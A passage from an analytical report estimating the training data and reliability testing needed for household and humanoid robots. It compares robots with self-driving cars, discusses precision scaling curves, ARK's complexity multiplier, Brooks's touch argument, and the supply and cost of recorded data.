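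Few of the robots were full humanoids. *EgoScale* tested a legged robot, the Unitree G1, and human data improved its success by over 30 points on two tasks. But the model controlled only the upper body, while a separate program kept the robot balanced. *Open-HumanWAM* leaves walking out of its actions. These experiments are about learning to use arms and hands, and they give no estimate of the data needed for work that combines handling objects with climbing stairs or crouching under a sink.

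Hours of recordings may also be the wrong thing to count. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra turn a few demonstrations into reusable skills, which it then combined and checked using robot tools, without any model being retrained for the new tasks. The system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 92.4% on a version with altered conditions. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that errors will fall as a power law with the amount of experience a robot can reuse. If they are right, a robot could handle a wider range of tasks by keeping and combining what it has learned, with far fewer new recordings for each task.

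Models that learn mainly from large datasets still have low success rates on unfamiliar tasks. RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, includes tasks for which models receive no demonstrations. The finished *Open-HumanWAM* model succeeded at 1.5% of these and Xiaomi's at 3.6%. Ma and colleagues tested a version of their model on 20 tasks on real robots, without further training. It succeeded 20% of the time with 14,600 hours of robot data, and 30.5% after they added 45,900 hours of human video. This test is closer to measuring general-purpose ability than most of the curves are, but two results on 20 tasks are far too few to estimate how many hours of data a household robot would need.

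## What rare failures and fine precision add to the requirement

Most of the robot models in these experiments fail far more often than a customer would accept from a machine working alone. Estimates of the data needed to make them reliable often combine the data that trains a robot to do a task with the trials that show how rarely it fails. Musk's two mileage targets differed in this way, with one for training and the other for regulators. The amount of training data a robot needs depends on how efficiently its model learns, but the number of test trials depends almost entirely on how rare failures must be.

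### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails each attempt with probability p, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A robot that has succeeded 300 times in a row could still fail about 1% of the time. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

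*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is a minimum, because real fleets have some fatal crashes. To measure a death rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². The requirement is much smaller for injuries and crashes, which are more common.

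| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is near the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

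The last row also assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A larger difference takes far fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive far enough to demonstrate safety before releasing its cars. Fleets have since grown far beyond the 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock assumed. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would cover their minimum of 275 million miles in about 16 months, and its driverless total has already reached 271.3 million. That total doesn't settle how Waymo's death rate compares with the human rate, because the minimum applies only if there are no deaths and the human rate covers every kind of US road. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company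 has mapped.

The evidence on more common events is stronger. Waymo had roughly 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, against a human figure of 58. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's expected number is 7.75, which is still 87% below the human figure. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 25%. The result weakens David Zipper's doubt that robotaxis crash less often overall.

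The number of miles needed to measure safety depends on how rare the measured crashes are. Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Even having no serious-injury crashes over that distance would be weak evidence of greater safety, because human drivers would have had only about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none.

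Waymo started driverless service after about 20 million road miles, less than a tenth of RAND's minimum for showing that a self-driving car's death rate is low. A forecaster who used RAND's figure as a training requirement would evidently have greatly overestimated the road miles Waymo needed to learn to drive.

### What GEN-1's unbroken runs establish

Generalist published long runs in which GEN-1, without human intervention, folded 86 T-shirts, packed over 100 phones, serviced over 200 robot vacuums and packed over 1,800 blocks. If every attempt succeeded, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3.5% for shirts, 3% for phones, 1.5% for vacuums and 0.17% for blocks.

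The shirt and vacuum runs are consistent with the 99% success rate that Generalist claims, but they don't show that the rate is any higher. A robot with a 99% success rate would get through 200 vacuums without a failure 13% of the time. If Generalist filmed several runs and published the longest, the evidence is even weaker. The block-packing run is much stronger evidence of a rate above 99%, since a robot with a 99% rate would manage it about once in 70 million tries.

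A run without intervention can still include failures. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, describes a Dyna Robotics robot that folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without intervention. Its success rate was 99.4%, so about five napkins came out wrong.

Ruling out rarer failures takes much longer. This table uses GEN-1's time of 15.5 seconds per phone and the survey's figure of about 40 shirts an hour for a Dyna robot.

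| Failure rate to rule out | Successes in a row | Packing phones | Folding shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 13 hours | 75 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 130 hours | 750 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 13,000 hours | 75,000 hours |

Showing that GEN-1 fails less than once in 1,000 phones would take about 13 times as many robot hours as the post-training data for the task. One failure during the test raises the requirement by more than half, because the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n, where n is the number of attempts. Someone also has to put the objects back after each attempt, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests of language models don't need this step. The result applies only to the version of the model tested, with similar objects in similar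 surroundings, so a company that retrains its model every month may never finish a test of a very low failure rate.

### Long tasks and rare situations

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't correct a mistake, it completes ten steps about 90% of the time (0.99^10), 50 steps 61% of the time, and 100 steps 37% of the time. To finish 99% of its 100-step jobs, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

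If a robot notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% failure rate per step falls to 0.1%, and it completes ten steps about 99% of the time. GEN-1 shows some of this ability. When a washer slips in its grip, it may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to adjust the grip, or use its other hand. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can correct fewer of its mistakes when cooking, because it can't undo burning the food.

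Rare situations also increase the amount of training data needed. If a developer collects recordings at random, the rule of three gives about 30,000 hours for a 95% chance of recording, at least once, a situation that comes up once in 10,000 hours. Collecting a hundred examples would take a million hours on average. Robot developers can stage many such situations more easily than car companies can, since tangling a pile of laundry costs almost nothing and endangers nobody. But robots in homes will run into plenty of problems that no developer has thought of.

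### How precision increases the number of demonstrations

Even a routine movement can take a lot of data to learn if it must be precise. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm on three tasks: inserting a square peg into a hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance, stacking slender blocks, and rolling a ball through a target. The researchers trained over 100 models by imitation and measured how success changed with the number of demonstrations and the tolerance.

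For each tolerance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with a smaller exponent at tighter tolerances. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents for the peg task.

| Clearance | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4 times | 110 times |
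| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times |

The researchers then fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate at tolerance P:

log N = m/(P − c) + n.

Here m and n are fitted constants, and c is the finest tolerance the system can reach. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially. For the peg task, c was 2.35 mm.

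According to the published fits, going from 10 mm of clearance to 4 mm multiplies the demonstrations needed for 50% success by roughly 15 to 60. For 90% success, it multiplies them by between several thousand and nearly a million. The ranges are wide because the paper's two sets of constants differ, and 90% success with the tightest peg is an extreme extrapolation. The evidence also comes only from simulation, with one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size. Still, the results suggest that precision and reliability require far more demonstrations together than separately.

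Better equipment and cleaner demonstrations lowered the limit, c. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, which made the 4 mm task barely achievable. Changing the demonstrations lowered c to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a computer program, made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 mm of clearance. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the researchers kept only the successes. Xu and colleagues think the corrections made the original demonstrations harder to learn from, because similar images were paired with different actions. A model with a memory of its previous movements might not have had this problem.

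Network size also mattered. On the ball task, success barely depended on the number of demonstrations until the researchers enlarged the network. After that, success followed the power law closely.

Tests on real robots give more reason to think precise tasks are possible. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of challenges for humanoids said he had expected inserting a key to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence managed it with cameras alone, and he concluded that "you just throw more video demonstrations at it". But Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate across these challenges at around 52%, with under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them. The robot also seemed to have learned the particular locks it trained on, since it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole.

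### How reliable robots are now

Rivière and Denain collected results for industrial, household and navigation tasks in February 2026. The success rates come from different tests, often run by the companies themselves, so small differences between them mean little.

| Task | Success rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the seabed and underwater pipes | Well above 99%, inferred from years of use | Commercial |
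| Picking varied items or unloading boxes in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Commercial |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 24-hour run |
| Inserting connectors into battery packs | 99%, according to the manufacturer | Factory |
| Sorting packages | 95% | One-hour demonstration |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Demonstration |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | Demonstration |
| Folding jeans | 75% | Demonstration |

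Robots navigate well partly because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course without consequences, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse robots handle objects reliably because their owners can design the building around them. The survey found much less evidence that robots stay reliable with new objects or in new places.

An average success rate over household tasks can therefore vary widely, depending on the tasks and the test. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a figure from Stanford's AI Index that seems to contradict the napkin and T-shirt results, but both can be true because folding one kind of item on a table is a small part of housework.

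### How rarely a robot has to fail

For many jobs, the acceptable failure rate is far higher than for driving. A badly folded towel wastes a few seconds of someone's time. Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, and the service was usable even though about 1% of them, or roughly 2,000, failed the quality check. Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, calls a person when it can't handle an item. In homes, Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a $20,000 robot that does laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability.

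That argument covers only failures to finish the job, but a robot can cause injuries, fires and floods even while completing its task. Vulcan works in a zone without people, so its reliability figures are little evidence of what would happen if a child walked up to it. A home robot may be heavy enough to hurt someone if it falls, and there may be nobody nearby to stop it. Greater ability can also add risk. Generalist says GEN-1's improvised movements, such as reaching for a falling object, help it recover but can be a liability, because they have physical consequences the user may not want.

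A robot therefore needs at least two targets, one for failed tasks and a much stricter one for harm. Suppose 100,000 home robots each do 100 tasks a day. If one task in a million injures someone, the robots will injure ten people a day, which no company could defend. Ruling out that rate would take 3 million tasks without an injury, which 1,000 robots could complete in a month. Ruling out one injury in a billion tasks would take 1,000 robots 82 years.

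These numbers are for testing. More demonstrations are one way to meet the stricter target, but a manufacturer can also make the arms lighter, limit their force, keep the robot away from stoves, or have a remote operator watch the riskier jobs. Each of these reduces harm without requiring the model to learn anything, but also makes the robot less useful. A company that wants a robot to lift an elderly person out of bed, for example, can't rely on weak arms for safety.

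### How the target changes the estimate

Suppose a robot needs 1,000 hours of demonstrations to succeed at a job 90% of the time. The table shows how many hours it would need for higher success rates if its failure rate followed the peg-insertion curves.

| Exponent | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72, as with 10 mm of clearance | 24,000 hours | 600,000 hours |
| 0.49, as with 6 mm | 110,000 hours | 12 million hours |
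| 0.35, as with 5 mm | 720,000 hours | 520 million hours |

In the last row, the same curve and the same robot give a requirement of under a million hours if a forecaster accepts one failure in every 100 attempts, and half a billion if the forecaster accepts only one in 1,000. A difference in the accepted failure rate could explain most of the gap between Wing's million hours and Goldberg's 877 million, but neither of them states a failure rate.

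The curves probably overstate how much data a good developer would need, because they describe a model that learns only from demonstrations, not from practice. Reinforcement learning was one of the changes that took GEN-1 to 99%, but nobody has published a similar account of reaching 99.9%.

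## Estimates that compare driving and humanoid work directly

Companies know much more about training cars than about training robots, so some forecasters start with the car and estimate how much harder the robot will be. ARK Invest, a US fund manager that specialises in new technology, estimates that it will be about 200,000 times harder, while Elon Musk has said ten times.

### ARK's factor of 200,000

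In *ロボティクス*, the robotics chapter of the Japanese edition of ARK's annual *Big Ideas* report, Korus and TK (2026) compare a humanoid with a robotaxi in nine respects and multiply the results.

| Factor | Humanoid relative to robotaxi | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) | 13 | 13 |
| Control rate | 4 | 52 |
| Lower-body movements | 10 | 520 |
| Upper-body movements | 30 | 15,600 |
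| Tracking of nearby objects | 4 | 62,400 |
| Kinds of object | 4 | 249,600 |
| Unstructured surroundings | 5 | 1,248,000 |
| Variety of tasks | 16 | 19,968,000 |
| Tolerance of errors | 0.01 | 199,680 |

The last factor lowers the total because more mistakes are acceptable from a robot than from a car. In a video lesson for Interactive Brokers, ARK's Akaash TK points out that a robot stumbling at a kitchen counter does less harm than a two-ton car making a mistake at 60 mph.

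Joints and control rates are the only factors a reader could look up in a specification, and even those depend on what is counted. If a car has two controls, steering and speed, a factor of 13 means 26 joints. But the newest hand for Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 22 degrees of freedom, according to TK's *Robotics: Leveraging Human Labor* (2026), so two hands alone would make the factor 22. The other seven factors are judgements, and although ARK credits data from Google DeepMind and the robot makers Humanoid and Figure, it shows no calculation for any factor.

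Several factors also seem to count the same difficulty more than once. A robot can make many upper-body movements because it has many joints, and an unstructured room is hard partly because it contains many kinds of object. ARK sorts the nine factors into five groups: physical load, mobility, perception, adaptability and tolerance of errors. This table shows what happens if we keep only one factor from each group, or make other changes.

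| Change to ARK's calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
| Halve the eight factors above 1 | 780 |
| Double the eight factors above 1 | 51 million |
| Keep only the largest factor in each group | 310 |
| Use Musk's figure of 1,000 for variety of uses | 12 million |
| Add the eight factors instead of multiplying them | 0.86 |

In the last row, the humanoid comes out slightly easier than the robotaxi. Adding the factors is no better justified than multiplying them, but the choice of method affects the result more than any single factor does.

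Multiplying is right only if a robot needs training data for every combination. Ten tasks in ten kitchens make 100 combinations, so such a robot would need 100 sets of recordings. A robot that could learn the tasks and the kitchens separately would need about 20. Real models are probably somewhere in between. Li Auto's driving model, for instance, steered around obstacles on highways even though its training data had no examples of that combination.

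Counting combinations can also produce numbers far larger than ARK's. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Paxton considers a two-armed mobile robot whose position takes 18 numbers to describe, plus 6 for each nearby object. If each number has ten possible values, there are 10^24 situations with one object and 10^78 with ten, about the number of atoms in the known universe. Paxton adds that only a small part of this space is useful. The same method gives 10^44 situations for a car among ten other road users, each with a position, heading and speed, yet Waymo started driverless service after about 20 million road miles.

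In a note, ARK describes its multiplier of 200,000 as conceptual and logarithmic, so the firm means about five orders of magnitude. Even that is too precise, because modest changes to the factors give anywhere from two to seven orders of magnitude.

### What the ratio would mean in hours

A reader could easily use ARK's ratio as a data requirement, though ARK doesn't present it as one. Multiplying Musk's target for driving data, about 330 million hours, by ARK's 200,000 gives about 7 × 10^13 hours. Eight billion people, awake for 16 hours a day, have about 4.7 × 10^13 waking hours a year, so everyone on Earth would have to record all their waking hours for about 17 months.

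Starting instead from the 670,000 hours that Waymo's road miles represent gives about 130 billion hours. Neither result is a sensible estimate, because the data a model needs doesn't have to grow in proportion to ARK's factors. Doubling the control rate, for example, doubles the number of commands in an hour of recording but may add almost no new information. ARK also divides the total by 100 because a robot can make 100 times as many mistakes as a self-driving car, and this allowance could be too small. On the peg-insertion curves, accepting 100 times as many failures would cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 600 with 10 mm of clearance and about 12,000 with 6 mm.

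On Tesla's earnings call in January 2025, Musk said that Optimus would probably need at least ten times as much training as the car to fill "the full range of useful roles", according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He thought a humanoid had about 1,000 times as many uses as a car, but that the training wouldn't grow by as much. Ten times the training for 1,000 times as many uses averages about 1% of driving's training per use, which is plausible if the uses share most of their skills.

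Musk gave no calculation for this either. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk claims Tesla is buying more training compute for humanoid robot* shows that he was talking about computing infrastructure, so by "training" he may not have meant recorded hours. If he did, applying the factor of ten to his later target for cars gives 3.3 billion hours. ARK's ratio would give about 20,000 times as many hours from the same target.

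### From Tesla's computing power to 2028

ARK expects growth in computing power to close the 200,000-fold gap in complexity between driving and humanoid work within a few years. Tesla's training capacity grew from 11 megawatts in January 2024 to 91 megawatts in December 2025, and ARK expects it to reach 1,080 megawatts in 2028. ARK's chart plots the distance Tesla's cars drive between human interventions against the total computing power Tesla has used. Both axes are logarithmic, and ARK extends a straight line through supervised driving and unsupervised robotaxis to a version of Optimus with human-level skill.

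The date depends heavily on the slope of that line. A task 200,000 times harder would take 200,000 times as much computing power if performance grew in proportion to computing power, but only about 450 times as much if performance grew with its square. ARK forecasts that Tesla's capacity in megawatts will grow about twelvefold from the end of 2025 to 2028. The rest of the increase would have to come from more efficient chips, better software and the computing work Tesla accumulates over the years.

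ARK has also given several dates, not all for the same achievement. Its slide puts human-level performance at about 2028 in the text and about 2030 in the title. In the video, TK predicted that by 2028 humanoids would be as commercially viable as robotaxis were at the time. That is a much easier target, because Tesla's robotaxis were only starting to run without monitors when ARK published the report. In July 2026, TK wrote that Optimus could reach human level "by the end of the decade".

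A bigger problem is that distance between interventions measures driving, and nobody has shown how to convert it into a measure of skill at tasks like emptying a dishwasher. Tesla was also adding data and changing its software while its computing power grew, so computing power can't explain all of the improvement. For Optimus, the equivalent data mostly doesn't exist yet. TK accepts this in the July post, calling data a near-term bottleneck and writing that the computing requirement matters only if robots or simulation keep supplying data. The forecast of human-level robots therefore depends on the future supply of data, which ARK's chart doesn't include.

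ARK has a financial interest in the outcome. Greengold's assessment for the research firm Morningstar, *ARK Innovation ETF ARKK*, lists Tesla as the largest holding in ARK's flagship fund, at about 10%. ARK Invest's *Apptronik Investment Thesis* (2026) discloses that another ARK fund holds shares in Apptronik, which makes humanoids. Greengold thinks ARK is often right about the broad direction of technology but has a weaker record of picking the winners. That is a reason to take ARK's interest in humanoids as a technology more seriously than its date for Optimus.

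### Roads and rooms

ARK's factors reflect real differences between the two tasks, even if the numbers are doubtful. As TK explains in the video, a robotaxi has essentially one goal, getting from A to B, and does everything through its wheels. Emptying a dishwasher involves gripping mugs, walking to a cupboard and putting them away, with the hips, arms and fingers moving together. A driving company can use nearly every hour it records to improve the same skill, while hours of folding towels may do little for a robot that has to change a light bulb.

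Roads are also more alike than rooms. Governments standardise signs, lane markings and the rules of the road so that strangers can predict each other, but nobody standardises kitchens in this way. Paxton quotes a description of the robotics long tail as "long and fat", meaning that there are many distinct problems and each comes up often. A household robot could run into several unfamiliar problems in a single morning, while a car can go a long way before it meets something strange.

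A car is supposed to touch only the road, but a robot has to touch things to do its job. Yun, of the data-software company Voxel51, gives the example of a shirt half-caught under another shirt. The robot's cameras show only ordinary shirts, but few demonstrations start from that position, and the right movement depends on how the fabric is caught. A rare situation for a robot can therefore consist entirely of familiar objects, and searching recordings for unusual objects would miss it.

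Car hardware has also stabilized, while robot hardware keeps changing. Steering and acceleration work much the same way on every car model. Tesla's newest Optimus hand has twice as many degrees of freedom as the previous one, so recordings made with the old hand contain no commands for half of the new hand's movements. Yun cites a model designed to work on robots it wasn't trained on, which succeeded about half the time without further training. Robot data may therefore lose value faster than driving data, and a company that redesigns its robots' hands every year may have to collect some of its data again.

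### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks humanoid developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people using their hands. Video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel or how hard they press.

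The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled several matches and took four times as long, although she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand.

Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text by relying on formats people had already developed to record and transmit what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech, and speech-recognition systems start from a similarly processed signal. Nobody has developed an equivalent way to record and replay touch. Brooks doubts that a model can learn dexterity from data that leaves out what makes people dexterous.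 He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

If Brooks is right, estimates in hours of video have a basic flaw. A missing sense would set a floor on the robot's error, like the floor in a scaling law, that more video could not lower. A robot trained on a billion hours of video would be as clumsy as one trained on a hundred million.

The evidence for such a floor is mixed. Reduced touch slowed the woman with numb fingertips, but she still lit the match. Brooks supports his case with criticisms from his colleague Benjie Holson, who listed touch, wrist forces and fine finger control among the gaps in current training. But Holson, who also created the humanoid challenges, expected a key to require force sensing and then saw a robot insert one using cameras alone. Cameras can evidently replace touch in some tasks that seem to need it. They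 may still be inadequate when the hand hides the object or the robot has to judge how firmly to hold something soft. Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but that doesn't affect the evidence on touch.

### Data as a by-product

People buy cars to get around, so a carmaker can collect driving recordings from the day it sells a car. Tesla's customers bought the cars, paid for the electricity and did the driving long before the software could drive alone. A humanoid is of little use to its owner until its software works or the manufacturer pays someone to control it remotely. This is the chicken-and-egg problem that Skild's Deepak Pathak described.

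Tesla illustrates the difference because it makes both cars and humanoid robots. By January 2026, its customers had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD. That month, Musk admitted that no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek. A year earlier, he had described an internal plan to build roughly 10,000 of the robots in 2025. Tesla had money, engineers and training computers for both projects, but only the cars had paying customers driving them.

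Robots already in use provide less data than one would expect from how many there are. Goldberg points out that thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but most of them repeat the same weld or paint stroke, and their owners save little of the data.

### How much a working robot's data is worth

Paxton thinks most of the data a robot produces is worth little, even when the robot does useful work. Customers want success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and the easiest way to reach those rates is to restrict the job, for example by keeping the boxes, table and lighting the same. The robot then encounters little that is new, and what it learns may not help with the next job.

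Useful failures also become rarer as the robot improves. Paxton describes a Xiaomi robot whose success rate at inserting self-tapping nuts rose from 90.2% at launch to 98% about four months later. In 1,000 attempts, it would have failed 98 times at launch and 20 times four months later. At 99.9%, it would fail once. Each failure gives only one example of a problem that may take many examples to fix.

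Paxton treats driving as an exception, because that one task is valuable enough to justify collecting almost unlimited data on it. Homes may be another, since a robot there keeps encountering new objects and requests. Weave Robotics and 1X can have a person take over remotely when a home robot gets stuck, though Paxton considers this a painfully slow way to collect data. He thinks data collected on the job hardly matters for some factory work, such as inserting one type of plug, because a company can record all the demonstrations it needs before the robot starts.

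Ambi Robotics, the package-sorting company that Goldberg co-founded, has the best published evidence on the other side. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, describes a model that first learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another, using 20 million images from machines at work. They then trained it further for two parts of the sorting job. Compared with Ambi's previous best model, its error was 19% lower in judging depth and 16% lower in predicting whether a grip would succeed. The depth error kept falling as they added data.

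Ambi had trained this model on only about 20,000 of its 200,000 hours of recordings. Satish and colleagues said that cost and computing power were the limits, whereas most of the estimates assume that the limit is the amount of data. A company whose robots earn money can collect more recordings than it can afford to train on.

Working robots may also fail more often than Paxton's argument suggests. Ambi Robotics reported in February 2026 that its machines had processed 150 million packages in over 250,000 hours, or about 600 an hour. Goldberg says that a machine drops a package a few times an hour. Paxton is right that good robots rarely fail, since three drops an hour would be a failure rate of only 0.5%. But a large fleet can make up for that, because over its history those drops would add up to about 750,000 failures, more than any laboratory is likely to collect on one task.

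The results are weaker evidence about general-purpose robots. Satish and colleagues measured errors in depth and in predicted success, not dropped packages, and both tasks are part of sorting. Pretraining on public image datasets instead of Ambi's own data raised the depth error by 23%. They take this to suggest that data from the same job matters, although differences in dataset size may explain part of it. If they are right, Ambi's data may be a poor substitute for recordings of housework.

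Wulfmeier's *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader case for learning from robots at work. Wulfmeier is chief scientist at Nomagic, which also sells warehouse robots. He compares working robots' recordings to the internet because both are by-products of useful activity, and he says companies currently throw most of the robot data away. He thinks general models trained on video and demonstrations can get a robot to perform an impressive demo, but that the last step to 99.9% reliability happens on the job because nobody can predict the unusual cases. Nomagic's older, conventional software catches the new model's mistakes, so the model can work for paying customers before it is reliable on its own.

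Paxton and Wulfmeier disagree less than they seem to. Paxton mainly argues that a narrow job teaches a robot little about other jobs, while Wulfmeier mainly argues that it teaches the robot to do that job and similar ones reliably. They differ on how similar the other jobs must be. When Ambi went from sorting to stacking, it stayed inside the warehouse and handled the same kinds of package. The evidence supports roughly the limited claim Goldberg made in a 2025 seminar abstract, that Ambi's 200,000 hours close the data gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills".

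The value of a working robot's data also depends on how developers use it. Yun describes a method from Physical Intelligence that, like DAgger, uses a person's corrections, but also trains the model on the robot's own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and cut failures by half or more.

### Why robots may need less than the comparison suggests

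ARK calculates its ratio as if a humanoid had to learn everything from scratch, but vision-language models can supply much of what it needs to recognise objects and rooms. If that entirely removed ARK's factors for kinds of object and unstructured surroundings, the ratio would fall from 200,000 to about 10,000. Cars can use the same models, though, so this advantage is partly shared.

Robots can also learn from people, who do most of the relevant work by hand every day. Recordings of people have already improved robots' performance in experiments, although Brooks's objection still applies to forces, which video doesn't record.

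The largest reduction in training data may come from choosing an easier job. A wheeled robot that does one task at a fixed workstation, with a few kinds of object, avoids four of ARK's factors: lower-body movements, kinds of object, unstructured surroundings and variety of tasks. Multiplying ARK's remaining factors gives about 62. Some jobs need very little data. According to Yun, Figure reported that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to train a flexible model for handling packages. Apptronik's humanoids sort and move materials in cordoned-off parts of factories and warehouses.

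Waymo started small too, but expanding was easier for it than it will be for a humanoid robot. When Waymo expanded from Phoenix to Los Angeles, the task was still driving, and much of what its cars had learned about traffic still applied. A robot that moves from sorting packages to dressing a patient has to learn a different skill and may need a new hand.

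## The supply of robot data and forecasts of when it runs short

To turn a requirement in hours into a date, a forecaster needs to know how many hours of data exist and how fast developers are adding more. In 2026, several companies announced collections of around a million hours, but they count different kinds of data, and the largest figures are for data they still plan to collect.

### What companies have recorded and what they have announced

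NVIDIA has a million hours of first-person video with tracked head and hand movements. In November 2026 it released 100,000 of those hours and kept the rest, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). The company Build AI has also released a public dataset, *Egocentric-100K*, which contains 100,405 hours of people doing manual labour.

The largest plans are Chinese. The online retailer JD.com wants to recruit hundreds of thousands of people and record 5 million hours of human video within a year and 10 million within two, along with a million hours of robot data. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) describes this plan and several others. In one, the phone company China Mobile and the robotics company Daimeng would use China Mobile's shops to build a network of ordinary people who record data with grippers, touch-sensing gloves and head cameras.

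| Collection | Kind of data | Hours | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | First-person video | Over 1 million | Used in training |
| NVIDIA | First-person video with tracking | 1 million | Collected, a tenth of it public |
| HumanNet | First- and third-person video | 1 million | Collected |
| Generalist | Recordings from wearable devices | Over 500,000 | Used in training |
| Ambi Robotics | Package-sorting robots | 200,000 | Collected, mostly unused in its published model |
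| Xiaomi | Handheld-gripper data | Over 100,000 | Collected |
| Qianxun | Real-world recordings | Over 100,000 | Collected |
| Egocentric-100K | First-person video | 100,405 | Public |
| AgiBot World | Robot trajectories | 2,976 | Public |
| micro1 | First-person video | 160,000 a month | Being collected |
| China Mobile and Daimeng | Grippers, gloves and head cameras | 1 million a year | Announced |
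| Xinghaitu | Real-world recordings | 1 million in 2026, then 10 million over three years | Announced |
| JD.com | Human video | 10 million in two years | Announced |
| JD.com | Robot data | 1 million | Announced |
| Tashi Intelligence | Data pooled from partners | 10 million, later 100 million | Announced |

The existing collections (the first nine rows) total about 4 million hours. A year of micro1's output would add 1.9 million, although its customers may already count some of those hours as their own. Five million hours is therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but nearly all of those hours show people rather than robots. Apart from Ambi's package-sorting data, most robot datasets contain thousands or tens of thousands of hours.

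Published estimates of the supply are much lower. Gasgoo cites industry statistics that put the worldwide supply of high-quality physical interaction data at 500,000 hours in early 2026. These statistics probably exclude plain video and may omit some companies. Gasgoo says the largest collections before 2026 barely exceeded 100,000 hours, but Generalist had announced 270,000 hours in November 2025.

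The progress of the announced projects is also hard to judge. JD.com reported in April that it was processing hundreds of thousands of entries a day, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. At 300,000 a day, for example, each entry would need to contain nearly three minutes of video for the company to reach 5 million hours in a year.

### What an hour costs

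Recording people is cheap, but preparing the recordings for training can cost much more. Chinese companies pay people about 20 yuan ($3) an hour to record with handheld grippers, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put the cost of recording an hour of footage at about 100 yuan and the cost of preparing it at 500 to 700 yuan.

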